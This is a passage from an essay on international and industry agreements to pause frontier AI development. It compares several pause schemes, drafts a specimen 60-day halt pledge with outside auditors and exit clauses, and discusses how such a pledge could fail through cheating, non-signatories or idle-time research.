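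Most of these plans cover stopping in more detail than starting again. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at eight sets of treaty terms, including the Montreal Protocol's, and found none that specified when the treaty's purpose would be achieved. The terms mostly covered how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke also grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. Progress in safety research is harder to judge than a fixed end date, which is easy to verify, but it is a better guide to whether AI has become safe.

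Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave after four months' notice if an outsider were catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

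| Scheme | Who stops | What triggers the halt | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Frontier AI companies | One company's model fails a danger test | Similar models and related research | Safeguards reach a set standard |
| Scher and colleagues | The US, China and as many others as possible | An agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | When development is safe, possibly after decades |
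| Plan A | The US and China | AI reaches the level of top human experts, in 2035 | Frontier development | Restart in 2040 |
| Finke | NATO countries and China | An agreement | Training above a limit | Conditions written within five years |

Finke's notice period would be a problem if it also applied after a proven breach. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time must exceed the time to restart by at least 6.9 months. A four-month wait raises that minimum to 10.9 months, and the catch-up time falls below that within the first six months. An agreement therefore needs to let a country leave quickly if its rival has cheated, while still requiring notice from a country that has changed its mind.

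### A specimen promise

The companies could combine the most useful parts of these schemes in a text like this one.

> We will stop training new models, using unreleased models internally, and doing research, whether by people or AI agents, that makes models more capable. Customer services and safety research may continue. The halt starts on 1 June 2027 and lasts 60 days, if by 15 May four of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have signed this text and Congress has authorised it. We will log all computing that we own or rent. Auditors appointed by the US government will work inside each company, check the logs and report publicly every two weeks. The halt renews for 60 days whenever they confirm that every signatory has complied. If they report a breach, or cannot confirm compliance, any signatory may resume after seven days. We will sell no chips, computing or model access to a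 frontier developer that refuses these checks. If the auditors find that an outsider is about to overtake the signatories, we may also resume.

The halt covers research and internal use because a narrow promise leaves gaps, as the cigarette companies' offer did with little cigars. All the companies begin the halt on the same date, an approach that worked for Eisenhower in August 1958 after Khrushchev's open-ended offer had failed. Only four of the five companies need to sign, so no single company can block the halt, whereas any of 44 countries can block the nuclear test ban treaty. Congress has to authorise the text because private plaintiffs could otherwise sue, the reason the cigarette makers gave in 1969.

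The auditors come from outside because Soviet whaling fleets, which had only their own government's inspectors, falsified their catches for decades. The halt renews in short terms, as the soy moratorium did in its early years. Companies may resume only for stated reasons and within days, whereas Gorbachev weakened his threat to resume nuclear testing by extending his halt after an American test. The ban on sales to outsiders copies the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. It would also prevent sales like that of a Norwegian whaling factory ship, which sailed for its new Japanese owners in 1934, in a season with no agreement in force.

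A sixty-day halt is short enough to limit the damage from undetected cheating. At the start of the halt, a rival with equal computing power that is six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up, so a company that resumed after one term would still be ahead even if the auditors had missed everything. That protection weakens once the company renews the halt. By Gan's formula for equal rivals, a secret programme that would need three months to gain a three-month lead at the start would need about 1.6 months after a year. To keep the same protection, the companies would have to shorten the terms or stop adding chips.

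The promise could still fail in several ways. If two of the five companies would rather race, the halt never begins, and nothing in the text would change their minds. Congress may not act by May, or may pass something weaker. Chinese developers would not be bound, and if the American lead is only six months, three terms would use it up. The clause on outsiders would then end the halt, assuming the auditors could judge how close the Chinese developers were.

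Researchers could also spend the 60 days working out better training methods on paper while the chips were idle, and no log or sensor would detect it. The company with the best ideas would then gain most when the halt ended, much as the Soviet Union gained in 1961 from having finished preparing its tests before the moratorium was over.
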